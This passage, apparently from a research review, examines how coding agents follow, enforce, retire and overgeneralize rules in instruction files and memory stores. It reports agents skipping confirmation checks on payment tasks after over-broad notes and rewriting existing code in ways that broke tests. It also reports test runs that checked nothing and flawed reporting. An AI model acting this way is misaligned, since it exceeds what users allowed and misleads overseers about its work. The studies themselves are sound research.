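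An agent can score lower on a task by following a rule in a file as well as by ignoring one. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four agents on small repositories. One rule required them to add idempotency keys, which let a service recognize a repeated request, and another required them to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents gave priority to the task. The fourth, Codex CLI, passed 99.0% of hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. The tests reflect the researcher's own reading of the second rule, and the conflict between the rules was unplanned.

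Task scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with a rule's content. According to Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that explicit prohibitions were the only individual rules that improved performance. They also found that randomly chosen rules did about as well as rules people had selected. If so, a better score is weak evidence that the agent obeyed the particular correction in the file.

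There is less direct evidence on whether agents follow instruction files, but it is more favourable. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Differences between projects may explain part of this gap, but agents also used more project-specific tools on the same tasks when they had the file. An instruction to use a particular tool is easy to follow because it tells the agent how to do something it already needs to do.

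Khatri's example is closer to a correction. One project's file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with it. The agent seems to have partly heeded the warning, but the comparison covers only four tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. McMillan's much larger experiment is clearer evidence that a line in a rule file can change behaviour, though far from every time.

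In real projects, violations of some rules appear to be rare. Ghimire and Damian checked 7,480 commits against written rules about which parts of a program may import which others. Of the commits with signs of agent involvement, 0.29% newly broke a rule, compared with 0.16% of other commits. There were only 14 violations in total, so the difference could be chance. The low rates also don't show how often agents obey such rules when they apply, because many commits probably gave agents no reason to add a forbidden import.

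### Rules that come from code review

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* reports that nine error types never recurred for a team that built its rule file from corrections. When a reviewer's comment described a mistake that could plausibly happen elsewhere, an engineer wrote a rule with its scope, its reason and a link to the comment. The agent loaded the file in every session and worked through a self-review checklist before presenting its code. In about four weeks, the file grew from 5 to 18 behavioural rules, alongside a longer list of coding standards.

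One rule resembles the logger correction. The agent had been inserting values directly into log messages, and a reviewer wanted templates that keep each value as a separate field. After the team added the rule, the mistake did not recur in the next nine sessions.

The nine sessions may have included few chances to repeat the mistake. Only 4 of the 11 recorded sessions were for generating code, and others were for reviewing code or investigating incidents. An agent that investigates an outage without writing a log message hasn't shown that it follows a rule about log messages. The lack of recurrences on this one team therefore doesn't establish that the rules prevented anything.

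The checklist also makes it hard to credit the rule file alone, because it prompts the agent to recheck its work. But the same model that made the mistake has to notice it, and the agent can tick an item without checking properly.

### Enforcement outside the model

Permission settings and linters, like hooks, can enforce corrections outside the model. Permission settings let the harness allow a tool or command, refuse it, or ask the user first. A linter checks code for forbidden patterns without running it, and a team can set one up to reject any commit that contains them.

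The correction determines which of these can help. For example, the logger rule differs from another that the same developer might give: "Write log messages that the on-call engineer can act on."

| Mechanism | "Use the project's logger, not print" | "Write log messages that the on-call engineer can act on" |
|---|---|---|
| Permission setting | No help, because the rule is about code, not a command | No help |
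| Hook on file edits | Rejects an edit that adds a print call | Can check only parts, such as whether the message includes a payment number |
| Linter at commit | Rejects the commit, however the agent wrote the file | Can make the same partial check |
| Model as judge | Unnecessary | Can assess the message, but makes mistakes |

For the first correction, the linter and the hook complement each other. The hook gives the agent immediate feedback, but if it runs only on the editing tool, it will miss a file written through a terminal command. The linter catches the print call later, before the commit. For the second correction, a check for the payment number would accept "Payment 4471 failed: error", even though that message gives the engineer nothing to act on.

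Permission settings suit corrections about actions, such as "don't push code without asking me", but they depend on the user paying attention to approval requests. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an Anthropic report that users approve 93% of these requests, which may mean that most are harmless or that people stop reading them.

### Turning a rule file into checks

Writing a check for every correction takes work, so Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, automated it. The system converts an instruction file into checks in four steps:

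1. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" therefore does not become a rule for the whole project.
2. A model rewrites each rule as a sentence that makes sense by itself.
3. A model sorts the rules into those about commands, those about code, those about the structure of the project, and design principles that need judgement.
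4. A coding agent writes a check for each rule and tries it on the repository. Developers can inspect, change or disable the check before it takes effect.

ContextCov enforces rules about commands by putting a small program in front of the real one. If the rule file prohibits `npm run compile`, this program blocks the agent's command and returns the rule as an error message. Other checks analyse the structure of the code or the imports between its parts. A model checks changes against design principles, but it can only issue warnings.

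Sharma tested the system with GPT-5.2 on 300 software bugs from 12 projects, using instruction files that a model had generated from the projects' existing documentation and settings. The agent had up to five rounds to fix any violations:

| Method | Final changes with no violations | Bugs fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file alone | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| Feedback from a model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
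| ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

The increase from 67.0% to 88.3% partly reflects the test's design, because violations were measured with the same ContextCov checks that had shown the agent what to fix. When a separate model compared the finished changes with the instruction files, it found no problems in 29.2% of changes made with the file alone and 30.1% of those made with ContextCov. Sharma argues that this model was flagging unrelated issues, which is plausible given how many changes it flagged. Still, the increase is strong evidence that agents can satisfy executable checks and weaker evidence that they followed the files better as a person would read them.

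*ZORO* (2026) tested another enforcement tool, which raised compliance with rules about the working process from 35% to 87% and with rules about the code itself from 59% to 75%. Agents can pick up many coding conventions from existing files, but those files contain no examples of pausing for approval. Process instructions were also among those that summaries dropped most often in the real sessions Salle and colleagues studied, so they have the most to gain from enforcement outside the context.

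### What the checks cost

A check can block work that the user would have allowed. ContextCov is designed to interpret ambiguous rules strictly, so the rule "Use pnpm" blocks three competing package managers everywhere, even if the developer meant it for only one folder. When people reviewed 384 violations that its checks had flagged in existing code, they judged about 83% genuine. The rest would have been false alarms, which could lead an agent to waste time rewriting acceptable code.

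Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study shows how these drawbacks arise in daily use. For six weeks, three agent tools shared one repository of personal documents and scripts, with a hook that inspected commands and a linter that checked commits. The hook blocked all four attempts to overwrite the shared version history by force. It also blocked a harmless documentation edit that quoted a forbidden command, and the same false alarm recurred weeks later.

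The hook also missed some of the commands it was supposed to block. It caught a Git command that discards uncommitted work, but not versions with an extra option near the beginning. A language model would probably recognize these as the same action, but the hook matched only the pattern written into it. Someone has to find each gap and extend the check. The logger check would also need an update if the agent began writing to the terminal through a function other than print.

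In a small replay of past failures, a linter check helped with one failure, while a written rule did not help with another. Without the check, agents that added a new workflow file left outdated totals elsewhere in the documentation in all three runs. With it, the linter rejected the commit and the agent corrected the totals in both runs that attempted the task. The written rule was about estimating how long tasks take, and it made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave greatly inflated estimates in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it. These results are not a direct comparison, because a program can count files far more easily than it can judge an estimate in advance.

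A check can also enforce its rule without achieving what its author wanted. The repository's AGENTS.md grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks, so Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a linter check to limit its size. The file shrank to 1,927 words the same day, but the rules moved into other instruction files that agents load on demand. Four days later, the total rule text reached the study's peak of 17,366 words.

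## Corrections that have gone out of date

Suppose the developer's line in CLAUDE.md reads "Log through payments/log.py, not print." Six months later, the team moves the logger to a shared package and deletes that file, but nobody updates the line. The harness still loads it in every session. Although the system has captured the correction, kept it and brought it back, an agent that follows it will try to log through a file that no longer exists.

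Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, checked the instruction files in 356 public repositories for one kind of stale rule, which refers to a function, file or other name that was in the code when the instruction file was first committed but has since disappeared. Their checker flagged at least one such reference in 23.0% of the repositories. Only 64% of the flagged references in a hand-checked sample were actually stale, but the method also misses names that developers added to the file later. Few references go stale (230 of 18,048 did), but a long file contains many references and so is more likely to have a stale one.

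### When the instruction file contradicts the code

Xu and Wu (2026) tested what agents do with an outdated convention in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects with working code, passing tests and an instruction file. In each project, the code consistently used one set of conventions and the file prescribed another. Some files prescribed print where the code used logging, and others did the reverse, so an agent's own preference for logging could not decide the result. The agent had to add a feature that involved four or five such choices, and the request didn't mention conventions.

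Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol attempted every project twice under each of two conditions, for 320 runs in total. In one condition, the user's personal instruction file contained an extra sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagree, and to list the disagreements in its final reply.

| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI with the sentence |
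|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code.

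Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict but usually followed the file anyway. In one reply, it listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Codex CLI sometimes rewrote existing code to match the file. It did this in 20 runs, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Agents can follow the file even when it prescribes worse code. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, found that agents followed a written standard over contradictory code in all 39 trials. In another comparison, agents chose the better form 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with a standard that required the worse form. For conventions like these, deleting an outdated file would be better than keeping it.

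Xu and Wu attribute the instruction file's influence to how the file and the code reach the model. Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md into a user message, with a preamble telling the model to follow the instructions exactly. The code arrives as tool output, and only when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that malicious text on a web page can't take control of an agent. An outdated line in CLAUDE.md therefore outranks the code that contradicts it.

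The success of the extra sentence fits this account but doesn't prove it, because an explicit order to prefer the code might work regardless of why the agents had preferred the file. A direct test would deliver the same convention as an instruction in some runs and as tool output in others. Wording also seems to matter. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) put a code snippet showing a new convention in the task description, which the model received as part of the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the convention in only 8 of 30 runs, while GPT-6 Sol adopted it in all 30. When the task description instead stated the convention as a rule that took precedence over existing code, the two models together adopted it in 59 of 60 runs.

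### When the code is what's out of date

The precedence sentence would do harm in the opposite situation, where the correction is new and the code hasn't been updated to match. A developer may write "use the project's logger, not print" because the payments service is full of print calls. An agent that gives existing code priority would add more of them.

Agents already tend strongly to follow existing code. When Zhu and colleagues asked agents to add a feature that followed a project's conventions, the agents copied the surrounding code in 359 of 360 trials, even though it used the opposite of what they chose by default. A written rule could overcome this tendency. In four open-source projects whose code didn't use the required format, agents produced working code in that format in 0 of 120 runs without a rule and 117 of 120 with one in the instruction file. The precedence sentence could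 make agents ignore such a rule, though neither study tested the two together. Every project in Xu and Wu's experiment had an outdated instruction file and current code, so the experiment can't show how many valid corrections the sentence would make agents ignore.

The case is not unusual: as Ghimire and Damian found, existing code sometimes breaks a rule from the day someone writes it.

Xu and Wu suggest that models should distinguish rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, while "we use print for progress messages" is a description that an agent can check against the code. The logger line could be either. It might describe how the code looked last year or how the team wants it to look next year, and the agent can't tell which from the code. A developer can remove the ambiguity by writing "New code must use the logger; older files still use print," which gives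 the agent a reason not to treat the old print calls as evidence against the rule.

### Outdated commands and paths

A wrong path is easier to detect than a wrong convention, because the agent gets an error when it tries to use it. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real lines that had become outdated in active projects: a test command, a procedure for adding a component, and the location of some code. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs under three versions of each line, in 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path:

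| Line | Left as it was | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The outdated code location did no harm because none of the tasks required it. When the procedure was deleted, some agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code, so correcting the line worked better than deleting it. Sonnet needed as many tool calls with the test command deleted as with the wrong command, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

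Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so measuring task success alone would not have revealed the problem. Sonnet made about 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the correct one. The researchers detected no other difference in effort, and this one was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. More worryingly, some checks tested nothing. The old test folder no longer existed, so the command found no tests and failed, but the agents had piped its output through another program, which made the shell report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check after fixing the bug ran no tests.

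Agents usually worked around the outdated path within a few calls, but only 21 of the 133 runs that used the path mentioned the mismatch in the final reply. None recommended correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file. Leaving the file alone was reasonable, since the task was only to fix a bug. But a maintainer who isn't told about the mismatch has no reason to correct it, and the next session starts with the same outdated path.

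Timing seems to affect whether the agent reports the problem. Sonnet mentioned the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs when the bug report named the faulty function, and in none of 20 when the report was vague. In the first group it usually ran the command after finishing the fix, to check it, and in the second it ran the command at the start, to reproduce the bug. By contrast, Claude Code, running the same Sonnet model, reported 79 of 80 conflicts in Xu and Wu's results. A convention conflict remains visible in the finished code, whereas the agent may consider a wrong path irrelevant once it has worked around it.

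### Replacing entries in a memory store

Memory stores face the same problem when a user changes a preference or a fact changes. Suppose the store contains "the payments logger is in payments/log.py" and the user says it has moved to shared/log.py. The system can update its memory in three ways:

- **Appending** adds the new entry and leaves the old one in place, so a search may return either or both.
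- **Last write wins** gives each entry a key, such as "location of the payments logger", and overwrites the old value when a new one arrives under the same key.
- **Retiring** marks the old entry as inactive, so that ordinary searches ignore it, but keeps it in an archive.

Appending a correction works only if the model can recognize the newer entry and ignore the older one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 74 questions about facts that had changed. For each question, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B received four numbered statements and were told that higher numbers replace lower ones. Both models answered every question correctly when the statements were the newest fact and three unrelated ones. When the old version of the fact took the place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In every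 error, the model chose the old fact.

Both models are small, and the test favours the old answers because the "old" fact was often true in the real world, while the "new" one was invented, such as that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. Some user corrections are similar, because the outdated entry matches the model's default behaviour and the new one doesn't.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of updating memory when stored information goes out of date. In the main test, an agent must choose the right tool for each kind of task, and the benchmark changes which tool works without telling the agent. A fixed program acts on whatever the memory returns, so the test measures the update rules and not a language model's judgement.

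The paper's method, also called TEPA, retires entries that new evidence contradicts. It counts how often evidence has supported an entry (s) and contradicted it (f), and estimates the entry's reliability as:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA retires an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow to retire an old, well-supported entry. If an entry had ten supporting observations, it would take 25 contradictions to bring q below 0.3. TEPA therefore also retires an entry if its recent success rate falls below 0.34, once there are at least three outcomes.

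The table shows success after the tool or preference had reversed, and accuracy in a third test where the new fact was stated outright:

| Method | Tool changed silently | User preference changed | New fact stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appending | 21.0% | 13.8% | 58.3% |
| Last write wins | 21.0% | Not given | 89.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% | 83.7% | Not tested |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 87.2% | 89.0% |

When new entries were appended to memory, agents did worse than with no memory in both reversals, because the memory kept returning the choice that had stopped working. Last write wins did no better in the tool test, where it saved only successful choices. The outdated choice stayed in memory, even though it kept failing, until the agent happened to succeed with another tool.

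The other two columns are closer to user corrections than the one with the striking 95.0% result. In the preference test, a version of TEPA that also tried out new entries before using them barely beat having no memory, and across all phases the two were nearly equal. When the new fact was stated outright, last write wins did just as well as TEPA. A user who says where the logger is now has supplied the new value, so overwriting the old entry should be enough, as long as the system recognizes that both entries are about the same thing.

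Recognizing this was easy in these tests because the keys followed a fixed scheme. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys in the tool test, TEPA's success fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. TEPA scored lower than appending on questions that required combining several facts (4% versus 8%) and on a very long history (0% versus 35%).

Matching keys also can't catch new information that invalidates an old entry without mentioning it. In one example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant planning their commute should stop suggesting the bike, even though the second message doesn't mention cycling. The benchmark has 400 such cases, each with one question about whether the old information still holds, one that wrongly assumes it does, and one ordinary request where the change matters. The best model answered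 55.2% correctly. Models often had the new information but didn't act on it.

Similarly, if the team rewrites the payments service in another language, the rule about a Python logger no longer applies, even if nobody mentions logging. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories depend on which others, so that when one changes, the system re-evaluates everything that relied on it. It keeps outdated memories as historical records, which is sensible because most of the deletions that models proposed in Tao and colleagues' tests were wrong.

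### Rules that a newer model may not need

A rule can also become unnecessary because the agent has changed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's six-week record of one personal repository is the most direct study of this. It lists 118 agent failures. The author fixed 23 with a written rule, 38 with code and 57 by correcting the affected document.

A failure of the same kind returned after 39 of the fixes. After 8 others, none returned for at least a week. The outcome of the remaining 71 is unknown, mostly because the study ended less than a week after the fix. Failures could have returned after anywhere from 33% to 93% of the fixes. A return doesn't necessarily mean the fix failed. Outdated documentation accounted for 48 of the failures, and each new check stopped one form of it, but another appeared within days.

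Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed each of five past failures with Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with its fix and three times without. Only one failure, outdated totals in the documentation, returned without its fix. Sonnet 5.5 declined to estimate running times in all six runs of that task, because the copied repository contained old deadlines that looked imminent on the day of the test. The other three failures never occurred, with or without their fixes.

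These three results don't carry equal weight:

| Past failure | What the replay tested |
|---|---|
| Quoting a decision that a later log entry had reversed | The rule was absent and the agent read the newest entry first, so it didn't need the rule in these runs |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | A written ban was present in both conditions, so only the extra automatic check was on trial |
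| Discarding uncommitted work | The agent never tried the dangerous command, so the hook that blocks it had nothing to do |

The evidence that a newer model no longer needs a written rule comes from three runs of one task. Zero failures in three runs is statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. The original incidents also happened with other models or in other tools, and the reconstructed task may have lacked whatever triggered the mistake.

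*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It measured how much newly added instructions improved compliance in older and newer models of the same family. None of the 12 comparisons between generations showed a statistically significant difference. Both findings can be right, because a better model may learn to read the latest log entry without a reminder, but it can't work out from general ability alone which logger a particular team prefers.

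### Expiry dates, reviews and re-tests

An expiry date suits a correction with a natural end, such as "leave the database tables alone until the migration on 1 March." For a convention with no planned end, automatic expiry would bring the original mistake back, so a date is more useful as a reminder to review the rule. Age is also a poor guide to whether an entry is still right. In the *TEPA* paper's test with stated facts, preferring recent memories gave 51.0% accuracy and keeping only a fixed recent window gave 58.0%, no better than appending everything.

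Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model version prompted each rule and when to retest it. A reviewer also needs to know why the rule exists, but Chakrabarti found a recorded reason for only 0.9% of instructions. Files with recorded reasons were rewritten wholesale 33% less often, but this might be because more careful teams both record reasons and need fewer rewrites.

Software can do part of the review. A script that runs whenever someone changes the code can flag every instruction that names a file or function no longer in the project. A language model can look for less obvious problems, but it misses many. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's test, a single audit by Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 known outdated statements, and three audits together found 64%. At least 93% of what each audit flagged was outdated. Nine audits by three models together found 30 of the 37 statements that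 contradicted another current file, but just 2 of the 5 that only the project's history could reveal.

Agents have difficulty updating outdated instructions even when they are told what changed. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) gave six leading agents skills written for one release of a program, along with the official changes for the next release. The agents had to remove what was obsolete and keep the rest. They scored between 29.9% and 69.7% on a measure that penalizes both missed and excessive removals.

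A re-test compares the agent's behaviour with and without the rule. If the agent succeeds both times, it may no longer need the rule. But the results are also equal when the agent fails both times, which means the rule doesn't work and the problem remains. This happened with the rule about running times, which made no difference to Sonnet 4.5's inflated estimates.

In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use 1,251 skills to show how often this ambiguity matters. They call a skill "uncovered" for a model if the model fails both with and without it. One published method retires any skill that changes the score by less than 0.10. When they used one task to decide whether to retire a skill and another to check that decision, this method retired 45% of the uncovered skills. Retiring a skill only when the model did well on its task without help reduced this to 14%.

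A high unaided score can also mean that the task was too easy to need the skill. Nearly half of the high scores came from tasks where the skill didn't help any of the other models tested. The right decision also varied by model, so a team whose members use different agents should test a shared rule with each agent before removing it.

A system can retire a rule without deleting it. In an example from *SkillCycle* (2026), agents in a simulated house had a rule against picking up an object they had already delivered. They succeeded 15 times without the rule and 9 times with it. The system made the rule inactive and kept its text in an archive.

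## Overgeneralized, conflicting and mistaken corrections

Overgeneralization means storing or applying a correction more broadly than the user's instruction supports. For example, a developer reviewing a throwaway script that cleans up one month of payment records tells the agent, "Don't add tests to this script." The agent saves the note "Don't add tests." A month later, it changes how the payments service issues refunds and writes no tests because of the note. The note left out "to this script," so it was wrong from the start, unlike a stale rule.

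The opposite mistake would be to save "Don't add tests to clean_march.py." That note is accurate but doesn't cover the next script, clean_april.py, so the agent adds tests again.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) defines these errors by comparing two sets of situations: sc(H), where the original conversation H justifies a behaviour, and sc(m), which the stored note m covers. The agent overgeneralizes when writing the note if sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). It overgeneralizes when reading the note if it applies the note in a situation outside both sets. A note is too narrow if it leaves out part of sc(H).

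An agent that follows an overbroad note exactly will make mistakes in every situation the user didn't mean it to cover. Suppose a user doesn't want tests for throwaway scripts, but the agent's note just says "Don't add tests." If throwaway scripts were 5% of the agent's coding tasks, the note would be bad advice for the other 95%.

### How notes become broader than the correction

To see how agents write such notes, Liang and colleagues gave five Claude models minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected with a remark such as "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. The notes were rated on a five-level scale, from permission for one action to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. Of the 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's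 instruction. The average gap was about two levels.

New sessions then loaded these notes before simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details. With a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without a note, each model skipped the check in less than 1% of runs.

The 93% figure depends partly on how one interprets the user's words. "You don't need to keep asking me" could reasonably cover more than one deletion, but hardly a payment made without asking. The test tasks also fell outside the original scope by design, so the failure rates don't show how often overbroad notes cause harm in ordinary use.

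Agents can also overgeneralize a complaint about quality. In another experiment, users described setbacks caused by feedback that had missed errors, and the agents saved notes about being more critical. Opus 4.7 then reported nonexistent flaws in about 60% of 40 sound arguments, compared with about 1% without the notes.

### Working out the intended scope

"Don't add tests to this script" is unclear in scope, like the remark about the logger. The developer may object to tests for only this file, for all throwaway scripts, or for anything written before Friday's deadline.

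The agent could ask the developer, but if it asked often, the developer would have to correct that too, and may not have thought about the next script yet.

The agent could also wait for a second correction before deciding how broadly the rule applies. If the developer objects to tests in another throwaway script, the rule probably covers more than one file. But both objections also fit a ban on all tests. To rule that out, the agent needs a contrasting case, such as the developer accepting tests for the payments service. Waiting also makes the user repeat the correction, which Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce to avoid. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that doesn't store feedback meant for one task as a new rule, but can use that feedback to remove an earlier memory that wrongly treated a one-off remark as permanent.

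Keeping the original wording leaves the decision open until the agent knows the next task, but the agent can still draw too broad a lesson from it. Liang and colleagues gave agents the transcript of the chore instead of the note. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted without the necessary check in 10% to 60% of runs, though usually less often than with notes. When the task involved a single action, agents took 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions with notes as with transcripts. When the agent was working through a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, transcripts led to about as much harm as notes.

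In one DC-Bench scenario, Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested whether agents avoided applying a rule where it didn't belong. The agent without memory scored 100%. The first version of their own system scored 40%, the next three scored zero, and the final version scored 100%.

### What repeated rewriting does to lessons

Many memory systems merge each new experience into their existing notes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested how this affects lessons drawn from correct information. They used puzzles in which a model has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

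Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set. The researchers then showed it the same puzzles one at a time, with correct solutions, and had it update its notes after each. After ten rounds, it solved 52.6% of them. When it instead wrote its notes from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

Selecting puzzles the model has already solved can exaggerate such a drop, because some of the original successes may have been lucky. In a larger, fairer test of 33 puzzles, each attempted in ten separate runs, average success was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

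The 19 puzzles came from six families with different rules, but in one example the final memory contained a single recipe: find the largest object, treat it as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out what remains. A new puzzle required only erasing objects of one colour. GPT-5.4 solved all ten test grids without the memory and none with it, because it followed the recipe. The recipe was correct for the puzzles it came from, but, like "Don't add tests", it had been stored without the condition for when to use it.

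Rewriting can also make lessons too narrow. When the model was given only puzzles from one family, its notes still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

The researchers then restricted what the model could do when updating its notes:

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes freely | 43.2% |
| Add notes only, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
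| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add notes only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original puzzles and solutions, with no notes | 76.6% |

Letting the model delete notes but not edit them raised accuracy by 20.8 points. When the model could only add notes, hiding the old ones raised accuracy by 20 points. Mistakes in old notes therefore seem to affect new ones even when the model doesn't change the old text. No restricted version matched the original records, so some information was already missing from the first version of each note.

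More capable agents had the same problem to a lesser degree. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory files, its accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, so its memory still helped at the end.

A user's short, explicit correction may be easier to preserve than these lessons, which came from puzzles. Still, the results suggest that agents should add or delete whole corrections rather than repeatedly reword them, and should keep the user's message beside any rule they derive from it.

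### How a deleted error can return

Deleting a bad rule may not remove its effects. Suppose an agent follows a mistaken rule to use print for errors in the payments service. The developer deletes the rule, but the records of earlier sessions still show the agent printing errors. A process that learns from those records could treat this as the project's convention and write the rule again.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use the term "error reproduction" for errors that pass from one stored rule to later ones. They traced which stored rules had been in the agent's context when it produced the records behind each new rule. They flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules that traced back to a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage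 points. This correlation doesn't prove that errors were passed on, because hard tasks could also lower success at every stage.

In a small controlled test of the immediate effect of incorrect instructions, Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in simulated apps. It succeeded on 23% without added instructions, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. Incorrect instructions led to only about one more failure than no instructions, so the test is much better evidence that correct instructions help than that incorrect ones harm.

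The paper's remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps records of past tasks and their outcomes, writes temporary guidance for each new task when that seems useful, and then discards the guidance. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it for reuse. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Discarding the guidance also worked better in both comparisons on a simulated shopping site.

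This approach is weak for user corrections because the developer's words would remain only in an old session record. The agent would have to find that record before it could derive the rule again, which the search-based systems in MemPABench rarely managed.

### When people or rules disagree

A team's corrections can conflict even if the system has stored each one perfectly. Suppose the team lead wants the payments service to use the logger, while a contractor prefers print because the errors appear in the terminal right away. Forge Decision Context stores both rules and chooses between them when it gives the agent its instructions:

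1. If the person asking has a rule in the conflict, the system uses that rule.
2. Otherwise, it uses the rule with the most corrections behind it.
3. If neither side has a majority, it applies neither.

This order works well for matters of personal taste, such as how long the agent's replies should be. For shared code, every step can go wrong:

| Situation | What the system does | Why this is a poor result |
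|---|---|---|
| The contractor asks for a change to the payments service | Follows the contractor's rule | Print calls end up in code the whole team maintains |
| A new colleague asks, after four corrections from the contractor and one from the team lead | Follows the majority and uses print | The count reflects how often each person had to complain, not who decides |
| The new colleague asks, after one correction from each | Applies neither rule | The agent falls back on its own habit, which was print in the first place |

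In a better order, the agent would first check what the rule is about. The person asking can decide how the agent talks to them, while the project's maintainers decide what goes into shared code. When it isn't clear who decides, the agent could show both rules to the person asking, which isn't part of any of the three steps.

DC-Bench provides little evidence about how well this order works, because only the final version of the system uses it and the previous three versions also scored 100% on the "conflict" scenario.

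One person's rules can also conflict. The developer may have said "always test payments code" in January, then "don't add tests to this script" in March about a script in the payments folder. Both rules are still valid, and the second is an exception to the first. A system that lets a person's newer rule replace their older one, as Forge Decision Context does, could treat the exception as a replacement and lose the January rule.

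### When the user is wrong

Some user corrections are wrong from the start. For example, a developer may insist that the payment provider never sends the same request twice, when it does. The agent can check a factual claim like this against documentation or logs before saving it, but it can't do the same for a preference, such as wanting short replies.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied what happens when agents save users' doubtful claims. In one of their 1,600 tasks, a user who runs an organizing business insists that discarding belongings is never right and that clients should catalogue and keep everything. After five messages, the researchers erased the conversation but left the agent's notes. In a new chat, the user asked for a decluttering guide for clients and did not mention this method, but the agent still recommended it.

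Sixteen models attempted the tasks in two personal-assistant systems, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. A judging model checked whether the later answers sided with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it. These four failures occurred at an average rate of 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. Agents weren't randomly assigned to save claims, so some of this gap may come from differences in models and topics. Half the tasks concern social situations, where the "right" view is the top comment on an advice forum, so not every claim is plainly false.

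Agents often recorded claims with more certainty than the user had expressed. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim as a settled preference, fact or procedure, and in 25.0% it left out that the claim came from the user. Wording also affected what agents saved. OpenClaw saved 77% of claims phrased as a procedure for future tasks, but only 7% of those phrased as opinions. A mistaken correction phrased as "from now on, do it this way" is therefore especially likely to last.

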